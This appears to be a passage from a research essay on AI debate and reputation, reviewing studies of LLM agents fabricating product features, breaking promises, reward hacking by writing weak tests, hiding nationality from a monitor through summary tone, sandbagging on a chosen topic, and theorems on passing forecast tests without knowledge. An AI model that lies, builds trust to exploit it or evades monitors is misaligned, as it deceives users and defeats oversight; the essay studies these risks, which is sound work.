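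However, the penalty alone hardly changed how much the models fabricated. Fabrication fell only when a seller whose reputation had just dropped also received a note to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. The sellers began fabricating again as their reputations recovered, unless they had a lasting reminder. With that reminder, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

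Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the models fabricated freely when they faced no penalty. But no group received the same note without a penalty, so the note's wording may have caused some of the effect. Simply explaining in every round how fabrication would affect reputation and sales worked much less well, leaving the fabrication rate near 50%.

The platform doesn't need to know the truth, but enough buyers do. If m is the margin by which τ exceeds the rate of mistaken complaints, a careful liar can avoid any penalty by keeping the share of fabricated features at or below

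*m × rate of mistaken complaints / (rate of complaints from misled buyers − rate of mistaken complaints)*

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and m is 0.5. If 60% of misled buyers complain, the liar can safely fabricate about 4.5% of the features. If only 10% complain, it can fabricate half of the features, and if 7.5% complain, it can fabricate all of them. Complaints about obfuscated arguments could easily be this uninformative, because a judge who has accepted one usually has no more reason to complain than a judge who has accepted a sound argument.

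### Broken promises in repeated games

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, announced what they would do and then chose their actions. Everyone saw what the others had done, so lies were exposed immediately, which should help reputation work. Each agent then rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5 and reread those ratings before the next round.

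How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. In groups of identical models, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. When agents lied most, their private plans had usually described the lie.

Some models became more honest over time. In Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, although all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round, 6% of the time in the second, and 12–28% after that. GPT-5.2, however, broke its word at least 90% of the time in every round. In another game, where one player had to make a sacrifice or everyone would lose, it broke its word more often as the rounds went on.

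Agents could also keep their promises without cooperating. When Claude and GPT agents played Diner's Dilemma together, they usually began by promising to order cheap meals and then ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order expensive meals. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while their payoffs stayed the same. Shi and colleagues ran no version without trust scores, so seeing what everyone had done may have been enough to make the agents more honest.

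### How far these agents resemble debaters

A seller of fakes, like a debater with an obfuscated argument, knows that it is misleading its audience and gains if the audience believes it. But none of the three experiments changed any model's weights. The agents only read about their earnings and reputations, so these could change their behavior only if the agents reacted to what they read. Training can make statements that lose reward less likely even if the debater never notices why it lost reward. The weak reaction to Yang and colleagues' penalty therefore doesn't show that training on a linked series would fail.

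It is more relevant to deployed debaters, whose weights no longer change. Such a debater may ignore its falling trust score unless something points out the reason. The 2026 experiments also made lies much easier to discover than they may be in debate. Buyers eventually received the goods and players saw one another's actions, but nobody may ever find out that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument was false.

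### Rewarding plans that span several debates

Linking debates in a series deters lies by making a debater's reward depend on how its statements affect later debates. The same training will reward any statement that helps the debater later, including an honest one that makes a future lie more believable.

Suppose a debater has a weak case in a debate worth 1 point, and would win half the time by bluffing. Conceding loses it 0.5 points on average, so training on single debates would discourage concessions. But conceding also raises its trust score, which increases its chance of winning a later debate with a lie from 50% to 70%. If the later debate is worth 10 points, that increase is worth 2 points on average, so training on the whole series would encourage the debater to concede in preparation for the lie. Sobel's enemy, who is truthful until the stakes are high enough, behaves the same way.

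Language models can learn plans like this from reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a program and then to write the program. The model earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed them. Ordinary training credited the tests with the reward that the program earned later, so the model learned to write very simple tests that a poor program could pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests.

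In another task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised this.

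The researchers' remedy, MONA, is myopic, meaning that it rewards each step without counting what the model earns at later steps. An overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future. The difference is in what training maximises at each step:

| Method | What training maximises at each step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The present reward plus the expected later rewards |
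| MONA | The present reward plus the overseer's present approval |

With the same feedback as ordinary training, the model trained with MONA learned to write better programs and to decide loans without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA removes any incentive to influence later rewards, although the model still has a reason to impress the overseer now. The proof is about what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out a model planning to influence later rewards for other reasons.

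The problem returned when the researchers based the approval on what actually happened later. In one version of the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision maker and rewarded the summary according to the resulting decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone. A trust reward that depends on how much a debater wins in later debates could fail similarly, even if training credits that reward entirely to the present debate.

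A direct penalty for a false claim also depends on what people learn later. This seems fairly safe if the debater can't affect what they learn, as with a measurement already made. If the debater can influence the outcome or the person who checks it, the penalty also rewards the debater for statements that make the check come out in its favour.

### When selection undoes short-sighted training

Keeping the debaters with the best records might seem to avoid this problem, because each debater would train only on single debates. Krueger and colleagues had already shown in 2020 why it might not. They had a simple learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices, with these rewards:

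| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round and 1 less in the next. A learner rewarded only for the present round should defect, and without population-based training it nearly always did. When the researchers added population-based training, the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations. Selection favours learners with high scores, and a learner scores higher if it cooperated in the round before. The learners cooperated even when selection took place after every round.

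Selecting debaters by their records could make them more honest, just as it could encourage cooperation. But it could equally favour a debater that builds trust and then exploits it, if the checks before each selection miss the exploitation. Developers who want selection to produce deterrence can't assume that it won't also favour other long-term strategies.

Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another, and cooperation mostly disappeared. Moving trust scores between debaters might likewise remove their incentive to exploit trust, but they would also lose their incentive to be trustworthy.

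In a simulation of a news service, population-based training produced systems that changed readers' interests faster and further, and moving learners around did not help. A similar process might produce debaters that gradually change a judge who learns from past debates. All these experiments used very simple learners, so they show that selection can have this effect but not how strong it would be in language models.

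### What short-sighted training costs

Training on one debate at a time avoids rewarding these plans, but it also gives up useful strategies that take longer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA and that researchers should develop it for much more capable ones.

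The drawback of myopic training may be smaller for debaters, because they can still plan their statements within a debate. A debater seldom has a legitimate reason to care about the next debate, apart from protecting its reputation. But myopic training wouldn't prevent obfuscated arguments either. Such an argument can be rewarded within a single debate, and Farquhar and colleagues leave undesirable behaviour within a single step to other methods.

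The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to study the effects of myopia in general. Its list of open problems, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, includes how a very low or zero discount factor would change the trade-off between a system's usefulness and the risk that it seeks power.

In economic models, an adviser who gets caught lying loses income but still wants the same things. Training, by contrast, can change what a debater wants in response to what it said. AISI also points out that a system that knows it is in training may try to avoid such changes, and asks how this would affect debate. Such a debater might tell the truth in training to protect its goals, even if its reward never depended on its record.

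## When a good record misleads

A judge most needs a debater's record when nobody can check the debater's argument. The record can still help then, because people sometimes learn that a conclusion is false without finding the mistake in the argument. If they never learn whether the conclusion is true, the judge has to assume that a debater who tells the truth about other things is telling the truth about this one.

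### Hidden flaws and unknown answers

Suppose a debater produces a 1,024-step calculation to show that an old bridge can carry heavier lorries. Nobody can find a mistake in it, but engineers can drive loaded lorries onto the bridge and measure how far it bends. If it bends too far, the claim was false, and they can add the false claim to the debater's record without learning which step was wrong.

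There are four possible cases:

| | Someone learns the answer | Nobody learns the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | The record gains an entry, and the judge also learns what went wrong | The judge can reject the argument, but its conclusion may still be true |
| Nobody finds the flaw | The record gains an entry, although the mistake stays hidden | The record gains nothing |

Engineers can build a record of a debater's conclusions by checking only the answers, which can make false claims much easier to catch. If a debater gave 100 arguments of this length for false conclusions, twenty spot checks on each argument would find about two flaws in total, while testing just one conclusion in ten would find ten false claims. Testing a conclusion also gives better evidence about whether it is true than finding a flaw in the argument, because a proof with a mistake can still have a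 true conclusion.

Some claims can never be checked, such as whether a patient who died would have lived on a different drug, or whether a different treaty would have prevented a war. Trust in an arguer on these claims has to come from the arguer's record on claims that people could check.

### A perfect record on the wrong questions

Suppose a debater makes 100 claims, and people can check only 80 of them. Those 80 are all true, and the other 20 are all false. The debater has a perfect record, but it is wrong on every claim where the judge has only that record to go on.

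The formula for the two engineers would give this debater's next claim an 81/82 chance of being true, or 98.8%. With 800 true checkable claims instead of 80, the chance would be 99.9%. The judge would become more confident, but the debater would still be wrong every time on claims that nobody can check.

More checks of the same kind can't show whether a debater is honest when people can't check its claims. A debater that is always honest and one that is honest only when people can check would produce the same record, so the judge can't tell them apart. Similarly, a listener in Sobel's model can't tell a friend from an enemy while little is at stake.

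This can happen without the debater planning it. If developers reward correct answers on questions they can check, and reward whatever the judge accepts on the rest, training could make a model accurate on the checkable questions and merely persuasive on the others.

However, a debater can keep its lies off the record only if it can tell which claims people will check. Suppose each of the 20 false claims has an independent 10% chance of unexpectedly becoming checkable, perhaps because someone invents a better instrument. The chance that people can expose at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

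If the 20 claims are very expensive but not impossible to check, developers could pay for a few of those checks. Checking ten of the 100 claims at random, regardless of cost, would find at least one false claim about 90% of the time, while checking the ten cheapest would find none.

### Easy claims and calibrated forecasts

A debater can also build a good record without knowing much. In a town where it rains on one day in 20, someone who always predicts a dry day is right 95% of the time. If 90 of the 100 steps in an argument are trivially true and half of the other ten are false, 95% of the steps are true. Counting only the claims that the opponent disputed would make it harder to build a good record this way.

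A good record can also mislead when forecasters give probabilities and are checked for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. In the dry town, someone who says "5%" every day is calibrated but has no idea which days will be wet. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) describes calibration as a foundational standard for evaluating forecasts, but one that forecasters can often meet without knowing the true probabilities.

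The forecaster in the dry town has to know how often it rains, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can still be sure of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022), many journals rejected the paper because they thought the result couldn't be true, and it was published seven years after the first version.

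Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example with a much weaker test, which compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. The forecaster keeps a running total of all forecasts so far minus the number of wet days, with a forecast of 100% counting as 1. They then choose the next forecast as follows:

- If the total is negative, forecast 100%.
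- If the total is zero, forecast 50%.
- If the total is positive, forecast 0%.

After the first day, the total is always 0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast differs from the actual share of wet days by only half a percentage point. The rule amounts to predicting with complete certainty that tomorrow will be like today. If wet and dry days alternated, this forecaster would be wrong every day after the first and still pass.

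A calibration test would catch this, because it would never rain on the days with a forecast of 100%. No predictable rule can be sure of passing a calibration test. An opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster has to choose each forecast partly at random, so that the opponent can't know it in advance.

### Why an ignorant forecaster can pass

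Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against such an opponent, whom he calls the rainmaker:

1. The two play for a fixed number of days. Each day the rainmaker chooses rain or no rain, and the forecaster chooses a multiple of 10%. Both can see what happened on earlier days.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster could announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 10%.
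3. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true probability would then be between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck would typically add an error of at most 5 percentage points, so it would rain on 60–80% of those days. The forecast would be off by at most 10 points.
4. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan.
5. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can choose at random. If a player has a good reply to every plan, the theorem implies that the player also has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them.

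The forecaster can use this strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker's plan. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. Reducing it to 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and reducing it to 5 points takes at most 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

The minimax proof shows that such a strategy exists but not how to find one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes how to find one by choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve.

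The same reasoning applies to much more than calibration. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni considered any test that gives its verdict after a finite number of days. Suppose that it passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. He proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can then also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. In general:

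*If P(pass) ≥ 1 − ε for true forecasts under every possible process, then some random strategy has P(pass) ≥ 1 − ε for every possible sequence of outcomes.*

Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to tests with no deadline, which can reject a forecaster on any day but may never finally approve one. The extension covers every such test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Harsher penalties don't screen out ignorant experts. Suppose a contract pays an expert at the start and punishes them if they later fail the test. If an informed expert would accept the contract whatever the true probabilities are, an ignorant expert who plans for the worst case will accept it too, with at most a tiny increase in pay.

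A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can reliably pass some tests of forecasting skill, but only by knowing which test will be used, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several. One safeguard is to keep that choice secret, because no single strategy gives an ignorant forecaster a guaranteed chance of passing all the tests of this kind.

The tester can also accept some risk of rejecting a true expert. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester starts with beliefs about how the world might work and lets true experts fail in cases those beliefs make unlikely.

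Another way is to ask the forecaster for a complete theory at the start, rather than just one forecast a day. The theory must include what they would forecast in circumstances that may never arise. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of such theories that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. Few people could write out a theory like this, but developers can save a model's weights and ask the model what it would have forecast after different weather. However, the known tests of this kind are too demanding to run in practice.

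### Comparing two forecasters

A single forecaster is hard to test partly because the tester doesn't know how predictable the weather is. Someone who says "50%" every day might be ignorant, or rain might be as unpredictable as a coin toss. If a second forecaster regularly does better, the tester learns that better forecasts were possible.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test resembling the way people build reputations can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. It needs only a fixed number of days for any desired level of precision. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) also compares two experts by their likelihood ratio. A tester can start with even odds on which forecaster is the informed one, and multiply the odds each day by

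*probability Alice gave to what happened / probability Bob gave to what happened*

Suppose Alice knows the true probability of rain, which is 90% on some days and 10% on others, while Bob always says 50%. When the more likely weather occurs, the odds on Alice are multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. When it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the more likely weather occurs on 18 days out of 20, the odds on Alice rise from even to about 1,570 to one.

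Bob can't escape by choosing his forecasts more cleverly. Suppose Alice gives the true probability p and Bob gives q. The average factor by which the odds on Bob change is

*p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1*

So whatever Bob says, he can't expect to gain on Alice. The chance that he will ever be ahead by 20 to one is then at most 1 in 20, by a standard result about such sequences. He can keep level only by making almost the same forecasts as she does, in which case believing him does little harm.

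Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a test called cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose Alice gave a 90% chance of rain and Bob gave 50% on the same 200 days, and it rained on 180 of them. Bob fails on those days even if it rained on exactly half of all the days he said 50%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the other forecasters do, but one who doesn't will fail except under a set of possible processes that is small in a technical sense.

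These tests work best when at least one forecaster is informed. If neither is, a comparison may show who did better without showing that either knew anything. Feinberg and Stewart describe a related test that several ignorant forecasters can't all cheat at once, but some true experts fail it.

### Forecasters with limited computing power

Sandroni's theorem also assumes that an ignorant forecaster can compute the strategy it describes. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) shows that computing that strategy can require solving extremely hard problems.

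An earlier, 2006 version of their paper gives an example based on factoring. Wet and dry days can stand for ones and zeros, so a long stretch of weather can encode a number followed by a list of its prime factors. The forecaster fails if the correct factors appear after the forecasts gave them a probability below, say, 5%. Someone who knows the true probabilities seldom fails, because events with a probability below 5% seldom happen.

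Because the correct factors of any number might appear, an ignorant forecaster must always give them a probability of at least 5%. But anyone who could do that could factor numbers such as RSA-2048 by drawing guesses from their own forecasts, which would take about 20 tries on average. Fortnow and Vohra also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that an ideal debate can settle.

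These tests are artificial, however. Researchers have found fast ways to cheat on ordinary calibration tests, so good calibration alone is no reason to trust a debater, even one with limited computing power.

### How far these results apply to debate

The theorems give some support for comparing debaters instead of testing each one alone. If two separately trained debaters state probabilities for the same checkable claims, a judge can use their records to tell which was better informed, even without knowing how hard the questions were.

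Barnes and Christiano already score debaters' probabilities against each other. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the reward went to whoever gave the higher probability to the right answer, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. They instead score how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. With natural logarithms, exaggerating gains the dishonest debater about 0.02 if the claim is true and costs it about 5.3 if it is false. On average it loses:

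*0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09*

In self-play, though, both debaters have the same weights, so there is no better-informed model for a comparison to identify. Debaters also usually choose what to claim, whereas the two forecasters answer the same question every day. Unless the judge chose the claims used to compare the debaters, each could pick claims it found easy.

A more serious limit is that these theorems cover only cases where people eventually see every outcome. They are also about telling knowledge from ignorance, while a debater who makes an obfuscated argument knows that its conclusion is false. A debater could have the best forecasting record of any model and still lie about something that nobody will ever check.

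### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Risk analysts often need experts' opinions on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how far radioactive material would spread after an accident. Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding how much weight to give each expert. The experts first answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below.

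With 20 questions, the three figures divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It falls very quickly as the errors grow:

| True values in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
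| 2, 8, 8, 2 | about 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | about 0.00014 |

The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the result to weight the expert's answer to the question that matters. A badly overconfident expert therefore has almost no influence.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). For each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration with precision, the weighted opinions beat a simple average in 26 studies. If the methods were equally good, this would happen less than once in 1,000 times. The weighted opinions did better mainly because they were much more precise, though they were somewhat worse calibrated on the held-out questions than the simple average.

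In a 2008 comment on the method, Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, set the experts' weights using the rest, and found no significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this is unfair to the method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight on that question.

Even if Cooke is right, the 33 studies show only that performance on some checkable questions helps predict performance on similar ones, because the held-out questions also had known answers. The studies can't show that it helps predict performance on the questions the analyst cares about, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely test this directly. The method may also work less well for an expert with a stake in the result, who could answer the calibration questions honestly and slant only the answer that matters.

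### Trusted authors and unchecked proofs

In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described how a good reputation can protect a false proof. In 1993 he had written a paper that became important in his field. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. He discovered the mistake in 1999–2000, while giving lectures in which Pierre Deligne checked every step. He was able to prove a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications.

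Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. De Branges's bad record, by contrast, made people slow to read a correct proof.

Another of Voevodsky's cases is closer to an obfuscated argument. In 1998, Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published several years earlier. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in their proof or his counterexample. Other mathematicians stopped relying on the theorem, but nobody challenged the pair, who by then had strong reputations. Voevodsky remained sure the theorem was right until 2013, when he realised it was false.

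A counterexample can show that a theorem is false without identifying the flaw in its proof, but Simpson's was itself a difficult argument, so mathematicians had to check it or trust him. An answer may therefore stay in dispute for years after someone finds it. Voevodsky's solution was to have computers check proofs, which makes the author's reputation much less important.

### Rating agencies and complex products

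Rating agencies such as Moody's had judged ordinary corporate bonds for decades, and investors could compare the ratings with how the bonds performed. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies earned more and more from rating complex products built from thousands of mortgages. These products had little history against which investors could check the ratings. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

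This doesn't prove that the agencies inflated ratings on purpose, since they may simply have been wrong about house prices. But Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet showed in *Rating the Raters* (2009) why concern for reputation might not have stopped them. In their model, this concern keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If rating those products becomes a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings.

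An AI debater could be in a similar position. As long as most of its reward comes from checkable claims, it has a lot to lose by being caught in a lie. If people start to use it mainly for questions nobody can check, lying becomes more rewarding just when its reputation is strongest.

### Debaters that behave differently by topic

There is some evidence that what a debater learns on one topic may not carry over to another. Brown, Kirch and colleagues used debate to train models that initially underperformed on every topic. In some runs, they instructed the debaters to keep underperforming on one topic. Training on the other topics then barely improved the debaters' accuracy on that topic. Without the instruction, the improvement carried over almost completely.

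A judge with a record of only the other topics would have seen these debaters improve, and might have expected the same improvement on the chosen topic. The judge easily detected and penalised what the debaters were doing, so they weren't skilful at hiding it. Brown and colleagues think the main cause was the instruction, which put the model in a different frame of reasoning that training on the other topics hadn't affected.

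The experiment used small models and quiz questions with known answers. The researchers also told the debaters where to underperform, so the result doesn't show that models would underperform unprompted, or that they would choose to do so on topics people can't check.

Some people who work on debate are more optimistic. From experience with current models, they expect what a model learns on verifiable questions to generalise usefully to less verifiable ones. They think researchers should mainly ask how much effort it takes to make that generalisation more reliable through debate. The runs without the instruction fit this view, although they show transfer only between topics with known answers.

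Barnes and Christiano see two ways forward if debaters can't find the flaws in long arguments. One is to trust the model's generalisation, and the other is to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. They note that a model can learn things in two broad ways, by reasoning step by step or by finding patterns in data, and that debate is designed for the first. In the discussion under their post, Barnes suggests that a method called imitative generalisation might help with knowledge learned from patterns.

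Developers could measure part of this directly by giving a debater questions that seem uncheckable but whose answers the developers know, such as the results of unpublished experiments. If the debater answered 30 out of 30 correctly, the formula for the two engineers would give a 97% chance that it would answer the next such test question correctly. That estimate would apply to questions nobody can check only if those questions were no harder than the test questions and the debater couldn't tell the two apart.
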